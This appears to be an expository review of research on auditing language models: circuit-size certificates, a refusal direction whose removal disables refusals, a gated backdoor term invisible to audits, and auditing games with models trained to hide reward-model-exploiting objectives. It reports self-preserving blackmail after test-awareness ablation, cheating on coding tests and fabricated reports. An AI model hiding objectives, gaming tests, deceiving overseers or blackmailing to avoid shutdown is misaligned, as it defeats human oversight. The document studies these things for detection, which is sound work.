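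To establish a claim, the experiments have to rule out every mechanism that would make it false. The hardest one to rule out is the one whose results would look most like the real network's. He and colleagues define the information distance, D\*, as the rate at which the best mix of experiments distinguishes the two:

D\* = max over w of [min over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ × KL(results of a under θ ‖ results of a under θ′)]

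Here θ is the real mechanism, θ′ is any mechanism that would make the claim false, a is a type of experiment, and wₐ is the share of trials that use it. KL is the average evidence one trial provides for θ over θ′, measured as the log-likelihood ratio.

If D\* is 0, no number of trials can establish the claim. If D\* is positive, any certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs, on average, at least

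log(1/α) / D\*

trials. With α = 0.05, the natural logarithm of 1/α is about 3.0, which corresponds to odds of 20 to 1. If each trial adds 0.1 on average, the minimum is 3.0/0.1 = 30 trials. If each adds only 0.001, it is 3,000. He and colleagues also prove that an experimenter who knows nothing about the mechanism in advance can approach this minimum as α becomes very small.

They constructed a pair of networks for which D\* is exactly 0. One is recurrent, with four units that feed back into one another, and the other is a chain in which signals travel only forwards. After two steps, both give the same outputs with the same probabilities for every input. An experiment that only sets the input and reads the output at that point therefore can't tell them apart, even with millions of trials. But their integrated information, a measure of internal organisation that one disputed theory identifies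 with consciousness, is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and 0 for the chain.

Recording internal units solves the problem quickly. Recording one unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four gives the same odds in about four trials. Interpretability researchers can usually record every unit, so their difficulty is more often a small D\* than a D\* of 0.

### Equally accurate models with circuits of different sizes

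He and colleagues applied the theory to circuits by defining each trial as an interchange intervention. They take two prompts with different answers, run the model on one, and replace the outputs of a set of heads, at the last token only, with those heads' outputs on the other. The trial succeeds if the model then ranks the other prompt's answer above the original one. A set is sufficient if more than a chosen share of its trials succeed, such as 90 per cent. The circuit size is the number of heads in the smallest sufficient set.

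Models with the same accuracy often had different circuit sizes. Thirty small recurrent networks all scored 100 per cent at tracking whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. At the 90 per cent threshold, ten needed two hidden units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. For indirect object identification, GPT-2 small needed three heads, while five models with the same architecture, trained from different random starts, needed two each. Three Qwen models all named countries' capitals with at least 99.9 per cent accuracy, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed two heads, while the smaller and the larger model needed three each.

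Differences in circuit size can exaggerate differences between networks, because the size changes abruptly at the threshold. With a 90 per cent threshold, if the best pair of heads goes from succeeding 90.1 per cent of the time to 89.9 per cent, the circuit size rises from two to three or more, though the network has barely changed. In one language model, at a 95 per cent threshold, the size went from two to three and back during the second half of training, with little change in accuracy.

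The number of trials needed also depends on how close the success rate is to the threshold. For a set that succeeds 95 per cent of the time, D\* with a 90 per cent threshold is

0.95 × log(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.10) = 0.0167

so the minimum at α = 0.05 is about 180 trials. If the set succeeds 91 per cent of the time, D\* falls to 0.00057 and the minimum rises to about 5,200. Halving a small gap roughly quadruples the number of trials.

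In each of the five models with different random starts, exactly one of the 10,296 pairs of heads was sufficient. Méloux and colleagues, by contrast, found thousands of explanations. A test can single out one small set of heads if it specifies the intervention, the token position, the threshold and the size of the set.

But a set of heads can be the only sufficient one of its size without being the whole mechanism. The circuit that Wang and colleagues mapped in GPT-2 small has 26 heads, including some that detect the repeated name at earlier token positions. Replacing the outputs of the three heads that He and colleagues identified can change the answer at the last position, but on a normal run those outputs depend on the earlier heads. The trials also combine activations from two prompts, so in principle a patch could succeed through a pathway that neither prompt uses. A certificate limits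 the error from testing too few prompts, but it doesn't show whether the three heads are the whole mechanism or whether the patch works through a pathway the model normally uses.

### One sufficient set, or no smaller one

Saying that the circuit size is three makes two claims that require very different amounts of evidence. The first is that some set of at most three heads suffices, which a single example, or witness, establishes. The second is that no smaller set suffices, so the researcher has to rule out each head on its own and every pair.

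A search through many sets for a witness might find one that passes by luck. He and colleagues account for this by averaging the evidence over all the candidate sets. With 1,000 candidates, a single set can establish the claim only if its own evidence reaches odds of about 20,000 to 1 instead of 20 to 1. But evidence multiplies across trials, so the number of trials needed grows with the logarithm of the odds. The logarithm of 20,000 is 9.9 and that of 20 is 3.0, so searching 1,000 sets requires only about three times as many trials on the successful one. If a search proposes the candidates one by one, the method can give more weight to early proposals, which reduces the number of trials further.

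A universal claim that no set is sufficient needs no such correction. If it is false, at least one set is sufficient, and the test would support the claim only by rejecting that particular set by mistake. But testing every set takes many interventions when there are many sets. A pair of heads that never succeeds can be ruled out after two trials, since a pair with a success rate of at least 90 per cent would fail twice in a row no more than 1 per cent of the time. He and colleagues tested every pair in models with between 56,280 and 165,600 pairs, which took roughly 100,000 to 300,000 interventions per model. Ruling out all the single heads took about 1,000.

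They tested existential claims in seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, on indirect object identification, naming capitals and answering multiple-choice questions. Before running the final trials, they registered each claim, the candidate sets and the number of trials they expected to need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. The number of trials fell within the registered range for 89 per cent of the certified claims, and every certified set also passed on a fresh sample of prompts. They also certified all 118 universal claims they tested. In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, they established the exact circuit size by combining the two kinds of claim.

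The usual practice is to test candidate sets on a fixed batch of prompts and report the best result. In simulations with the GPT-2 models, He and colleagues set the threshold for sufficiency half a percentage point above the best set's true success rate, so the claim of sufficiency was false. The usual practice accepted the claim 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent of the time with 2,000. The certificates accepted none of these claims in 3,600 attempts. But they are valid only for the kind of prompts sampled, so a set certified on a dozen sentence templates could fail on others.

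The same method works for directions in the residual stream. In five models that usually refuse harmful requests, He and colleagues certified that removing some direction prevents refusal on more than 90 per cent of such requests. This took 120 to 200 trials per model. With the direction removed, the models refused at most 1.4 per cent of 572 harmful requests, compared with 65 to 91 per cent before. Adding a direction made them refuse at least 94.5 per cent of harmless requests.

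He and colleagues conclude that refusal in these models depends on one direction. The evidence for this dependence is strong, but it doesn't explain how a model recognises that a request is harmful. It also doesn't rule out other directions with the same effect. Ruling them out would require a claim about every direction in the residual stream, rather than about a finite list of heads.

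## Auditing a model for a hidden objective

He and colleagues knew which behaviour they were testing, such as refusing harmful requests, but an auditor often doesn't. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe an alignment audit as an investigation into whether a model that seems well behaved is pursuing objectives its developers did not intend. They say a model has an objective if its behaviour is consistent with pursuing that objective in a wide variety of settings, including settings that never came up in training. The objective is hidden if the model generally doesn't disclose it when asked.

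A few convincing demonstrations can establish that a model has a hidden objective. To show that this objective drives some suspect behaviour, an auditor also has to rule out other causes. To conclude that the model has no hidden objective, the auditor needs evidence about every input the model might receive.

### A gate that stays closed during the audit

Suppose a network's output includes the term

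max(0, t − 1) × h

where t measures how strongly the prompt suggests that the model is in real use, and h pushes the output towards a harmful action. On every input in the audit, t is at most 0.5. The first factor acts as a gate, and it is 0 on all of these inputs, so the whole term is 0 as well.

The term's gradients are also exactly 0, because a slight change in t leaves t below 1 and any change in h is multiplied by 0. Ablating the term has no effect. Patching in t from another audit input has no effect either, because that value is also at most 0.5. Averaging these effects over a million such inputs would still give 0. But on an input where t = 2, the gate is 1 and the term adds h to the output.

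A network without the term would give identical results in all these experiments, so more trials of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two networks. If h is active during the audit, a tool that reads activations might reveal its harmful content, but not whether anything ever uses it.

Other methods could find the term, because the weights contain it whether or not it is active. In a network this small, anyone could read the threshold from them. In a large model, the auditor would have to notice one unit among millions, work out what t and h represent, and show that some real input raises t above 1. The last step is essential because, if Makelov and colleagues are right, harmless dormant pathways are common.

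The training data may include examples in which the gate was open, or documents that describe the behaviour. The auditor can also try a wider range of inputs, such as more realistic test prompts. Setting t to 2 inside the network would reveal the term immediately, but would not show that any input produces that value. None of these methods is guaranteed to work, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can give some models backdoors that no feasible test will detect.

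### The auditing game

Marks and colleagues tested human auditors on a model that other researchers had trained to have a particular objective. The objective concerned reward models, which score answers during training in place of human judges. Those researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic articles, memos and abstracts that presented these errors as real findings. Finally, they used demonstrations and reinforcement learning to teach the model to exploit 47 of the errors.

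The model also exploited the other five, which this last stage of training had never rewarded. It exploited new errors described in a prompt as well, and did so more often than it catered to the reported biases of other groups, such as mathematicians. A model that had only learned 47 separate habits would not be expected to do either. These tests measured only behaviour, but they are good evidence about its cause because the rival explanations lead to different predictions.

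To keep the objective hidden, the researchers included a made-up error in which reward models heavily penalise any answer that mentions reward-model errors. They also trained the model to resist prompts designed to make it reveal the objective.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. They had to explain why it ended poems with a verse about the poem itself, and to find more than 90 per cent of the behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, all by finding the synthetic documents:

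| Team | Access | Route to the documents | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | A feature active on a prompt about worrying behaviour | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | A list of odd behaviours, then a feature active on that list | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Revealing answers, then searches of the data | 10 |
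| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Never found them | More than 70 |

Only 1 in 10,000 of the pretraining documents the teams received was synthetic. Team 1's single researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and examined the features that activated. One feature responded most strongly to text about errors in reward models, and its top examples came from the synthetic documents.

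Team 3 used prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer. The team had the model begin by planning what not to mention, and some of the continuations referred to reward models. The team was about to search the data for "reward model", but it first found the documents by searching for an invented name that recurred in the data.

Team 4 found fewer than 15 per cent of the behaviours. It could not rule out that developers had trained each behaviour directly, which the training data would have helped it do. The teams differed in size and experience, so the hours they spent are a poor guide to which tools work best. The clearest difference is that only the team without the training data failed.

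### What the internal evidence added

Team 1's quick success may not show that a sparse autoencoder can reveal knowledge a model is concealing. Marks and colleagues later used Team 1's sentence as the query in a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to the query, and a synthetic document ranked 20th. The search used a small separate model, not the model under audit. The feature might therefore have responded simply because the sentence and the documents were both about AI behaviour.

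Other results are harder to explain this way. Features for reward-model errors were active when the model wrote a recipe containing chocolate, whereas searching the data for similar recipes usually failed. On ordinary questions, 83 features were active more than 90 per cent of the time at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn, and two of them concerned reward-model errors. The researchers thought of examining this token only after seeing one such feature there, but the result still suggests that the model represented these errors when nothing in the conversation mentioned them.

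To test whether the features affected behaviour, the researchers strengthened and weakened them and measured how much the probability of a suspicious completion changed. Large interventions had large effects, but the features seemed to suppress some behaviours they should have promoted. The researchers could not explain this, so they ranked features by the size of the effect and ignored its direction.

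That ranking was useful for finding suspicious features, and it shows that the behaviour depends on them under large interventions. It doesn't show that the model adds chocolate *because* the feature is active, since in some cases the measured effect is in the opposite direction. Marks and colleagues conclude that interpretability can in principle help an audit, but that they would need more blinded experiments to show that it does in practice.

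Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. After they trained it not to confess, it revealed almost nothing, even when they asked it to write the user's side of the conversation or to complete a text about "the assistant". The text-completion method had worked 11.4 per cent of the time on the original model.

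They did find one feature that was active both when the model exploited several of the errors and when it read the synthetic documents. They take this as a sign that the behaviours share a mechanism. But they report no test of suppressing the feature, and in the original Llama model it responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text. They also ran no auditing game, so they don't know whether the feature would have helped someone who wasn't already looking for the objective.

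### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

One game with four teams provides little evidence about which tools work in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models for *AuditBench* and used an AI agent as the auditor, so that they could repeat the audit many times. The models have 14 hidden behaviours between them, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and praise reserved for researchers from Anthropic.

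Sheshadri and colleagues taught the models each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using either good examples alone or a method that also penalised confessions. Before the training against confession, the models taught with documents confessed on about 51 per cent of test prompts, and those taught with conversations on about 9 per cent. The method that penalised confessions reduced both rates to 2 per cent or less.

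The auditor, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits. The three best tools used another model to generate varied prompts. The most successful of these had the audited model continue raw text outside a conversation, and raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent.

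Five tools that used a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained on documents and on examples of not confessing. They made little difference on models trained on conversations and the same kind of examples. They reduced success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models whose training had penalised confessions.

Results for individual models could be much better. One of the easier models opposed AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 audits with conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's features pointed to regulation and governance, so the agent asked about those topics. However, two of the prompting tools led to success in 15 of 16 audits of the same model.

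Useful evidence did not always lead the agent to the right answer, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed the agent features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. In other audits, the agent barely used a tool that worked well when the researchers applied it systematically. A more capable auditor might make better use of the same evidence.

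Tools could also mislead the agent. One added a vector to the activations that was meant to make the model more honest, but the altered models often reported faults they did not have. The agent pursued these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. The benchmark doesn't fully measure the harm from false leads, because every model in it has something to find and the agent is not penalised for nine wrong guesses. A high success rate would therefore not show that the auditor can recognise a model in which there is nothing to find.

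### When a model's own explanation is absent or false

An auditor may not need to look inside a model that explains its behaviour accurately. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Pando* by training 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each input listed ten named fields, and each rule used one to four of them. For example, a model might decide whether to violate a safety policy by checking whether logging was off and oversight was low. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned no explanation, and some learned to describe a false rule that used entirely different fields.

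An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, along with the output of at most one tool, and had to predict the other decisions. The table gives its accuracy in per cent, with a margin of about two points either way:

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
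| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching resembles attribution patching but changes how the backward pass handles nonlinear steps. When the model gave no explanation or a false one, only relevance patching and plain gradients clearly helped. They helped more with identifying the fields than with recovering the exact rule. When the model gave no explanation, relevance patching raised the score for identifying the right fields from 61.6 to 78.4 per cent.

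Zhong and colleagues then examined why each tool's scores varied. Whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for 55.5 per cent of the variation in relevance-patching scores, 19.0 per cent for gradients and at most 2.3 per cent for the other tools they analysed. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which field was being examined. They could show that the model represented "logging", but gave very little evidence of whether logging affected the decision.

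This result supports using sensitivity as evidence, but the task suits it unusually well. A rule is a tree of yes-or-no checks, and every route through the tree checks every field in the rule, so any random set of ten inputs exercises all the relevant fields. No field is behind a gate that opens only on rare inputs and gives a gradient of 0 on the rest. Also, after an AI agent spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the method, its best version predicted only one or two points more accurately than relevance patching.

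### Behaviours that nobody planted

The models in these studies acquired their behaviours through narrow extra training, which can make them unusually easy to read. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked instead for odd behaviours that ordinary models already had. In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a short program containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min", and gave the wrong range of results in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30.

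They turned thousands of such experiments into a test. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and estimated whether a proposed edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as leaving it unchanged if the rate moved by at most 15. The predictor could also use one of three tools that read activations: a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to answer questions about activations, or a model trained to describe them in words.

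None of the tools improved the predictor's performance, and replacing the predictor with models from two other companies made no difference. The tools usually described both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour itself, but almost never how the two were related. For edits that did change the behaviour, the written descriptions of activations explicitly gave the cause only 0.6 per cent of the time.

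Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour is easier to find than a natural mistake because it appears as a concept that doesn't belong in the conversation. If "reward model" becomes active while the model is writing a recipe, an auditor will notice. A natural mistake usually comes from something in the prompt, which the auditor would expect to see anyway.

These results fit with Pando, in which tools that read a model's representations also did poorly and gradients did better. But the new test did not include gradients, and it excluded patching and steering because an agent that could intervene would nearly be running the experiment it was meant to predict. The results are therefore evidence against relying on activation readouts to explain a behaviour, not against interpretability methods in general.

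### What the Jacobian lens found

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens, which translates activations into words, to the model from the original auditing game. At the start of the model's answers, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words, even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in a comparison model without the objective. The logit lens showed neither word at the same positions in the trained model.

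Another test used a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had become more broadly misaligned. When it began to answer ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick". These words were almost absent from a comparison model, but they were already common in the tested model after it had read documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. The readout may therefore partly reflect what the model had read rather than what it was disposed to do.

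For both models, the researchers report only readouts. These are evidence that training left a detectable trace of the objective, which is useful for deciding which models to investigate further, but they don't show that the trace causes the behaviour. To test that, someone could suppress the "reward" direction and see whether the model stops adding chocolate to recipes. The researchers also knew which words to count, while an auditor would have to notice "reward" in a list that mostly contains words such as "assistant" and "chat".

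The researchers ran a suppression experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a scenario in which the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the prompt, which suggested that it recognised a test. The researchers then removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments. With these removed, the model said the scenario was a test in 3 per cent of runs instead of 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none.

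This is good evidence that the model's restraint in these scenarios depends partly on those directions. In most runs it still refused, often on ethical grounds, so recognising a test was not the only reason for its restraint. The experiment is worth running because, as with the gated network, ordinary tests can miss a behaviour. If the model behaves differently when it believes a situation is real, no scenario that it recognises as a test will reveal this. Suppressing that recognition inside the model is a way to reveal it, much like opening the gate directly in the gated network.

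The experiment is weaker evidence that awareness of being tested normally prevents blackmail. The researchers compared the altered model only with the intact one, not with a model that had an equal number of unrelated directions removed. The list also includes fragments such as "fals" and "hypoth", so the ablation may have made the model less sceptical in general. The ablation may also have produced activations that no real prompt would.

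Another experiment in the same paper has a better control. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted its work. This also reduced its dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 in uninterrupted reports about software bugs it had fabricated. When they removed 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. The same ablation left the untrained model at 0.25, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. On a second test of deception, the ablation made both models worse, but the trained one more so.

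### False all-clears and false alarms

Cancellation, redundancy and dormant pathways can each mislead an auditor in either direction:

| Case | False all-clear | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Ablating a component that drives two opposing pathways changes nothing | Ablating one pathway exposes harmful behaviour that the other always prevents |
| Redundancy | Ablating one cause changes nothing because another is sufficient | A spare component takes over after an ablation and looks like a cause in the intact model |
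| Dormant pathway | No audit input activates the pathway | An intervention activates a pathway that no real input can |

Suppose safety training left a harmful pathway in place and added a safety pathway that cancels it. If an unusual prompt weakens only the safety pathway, the harmful action becomes more likely. But if no prompt can do this, an auditor who ablates the safety pathway and sees the harmful action has shown only that the ablated model is dangerous.

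Redundancy is a particular problem when an auditor tests a suspected cause by suppressing it. If the model adds chocolate both to exploit a reward model and out of a habit learned in training, suppressing the first cause may leave every recipe unchanged. The auditor would then wrongly dismiss the objective. Testing for the objective with a newly invented error in the reward model avoids this mistake, because the model has no habit that would produce the same behavior.

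The false confessions in AuditBench show that false alarms from interventions are a practical problem. The added vector changed the models' descriptions of themselves, but these confessions did not describe how the unaltered models behaved. An auditor should therefore treat a confession obtained this way as a lead and look for the confessed behaviour in the unaltered model.

### Whether an auditor needs the mechanism

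An auditor could reply that this standard is too strict. Three teams solved the auditing game without tracing any circuits, and Karvonen and colleagues deliberately judge explanations by whether they predict behaviour, not by whether they describe the internal computation. A tool serves its purpose if it leads the auditor to the right document, even if it picked out the document for superficial reasons.

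When the aim is to show that an objective is present, the auditor can confirm a lead by reading the documents or by making the model display the behaviour, and the confirmation doesn't depend on how the lead arose. It still matters whether the tool finds leads that simpler methods miss. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which descriptions of activations had suggested why a model behaved oddly. They report that in each case Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

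Predicting a model's behaviour is also often enough to establish what drives it, if the auditor can run the inputs on which rival explanations disagree. Marks and colleagues distinguished an objective from a set of habits in this way. Prediction is not enough if the auditor plans to remove the cause by editing the model, because a redundant cause could survive the edit.

The reply fails when the auditor declares the model safe. The network behaves the same with or without the gated term whenever t is at most 0.5, so an explanation that omits the term still predicts every audit result perfectly. To rule out the hidden behaviour, the auditor needs evidence about inputs the audit did not include. The auditor could do this without a complete account of the mechanism, by showing that no input the model could receive raises t above 1, or that the model remains safe when one does.
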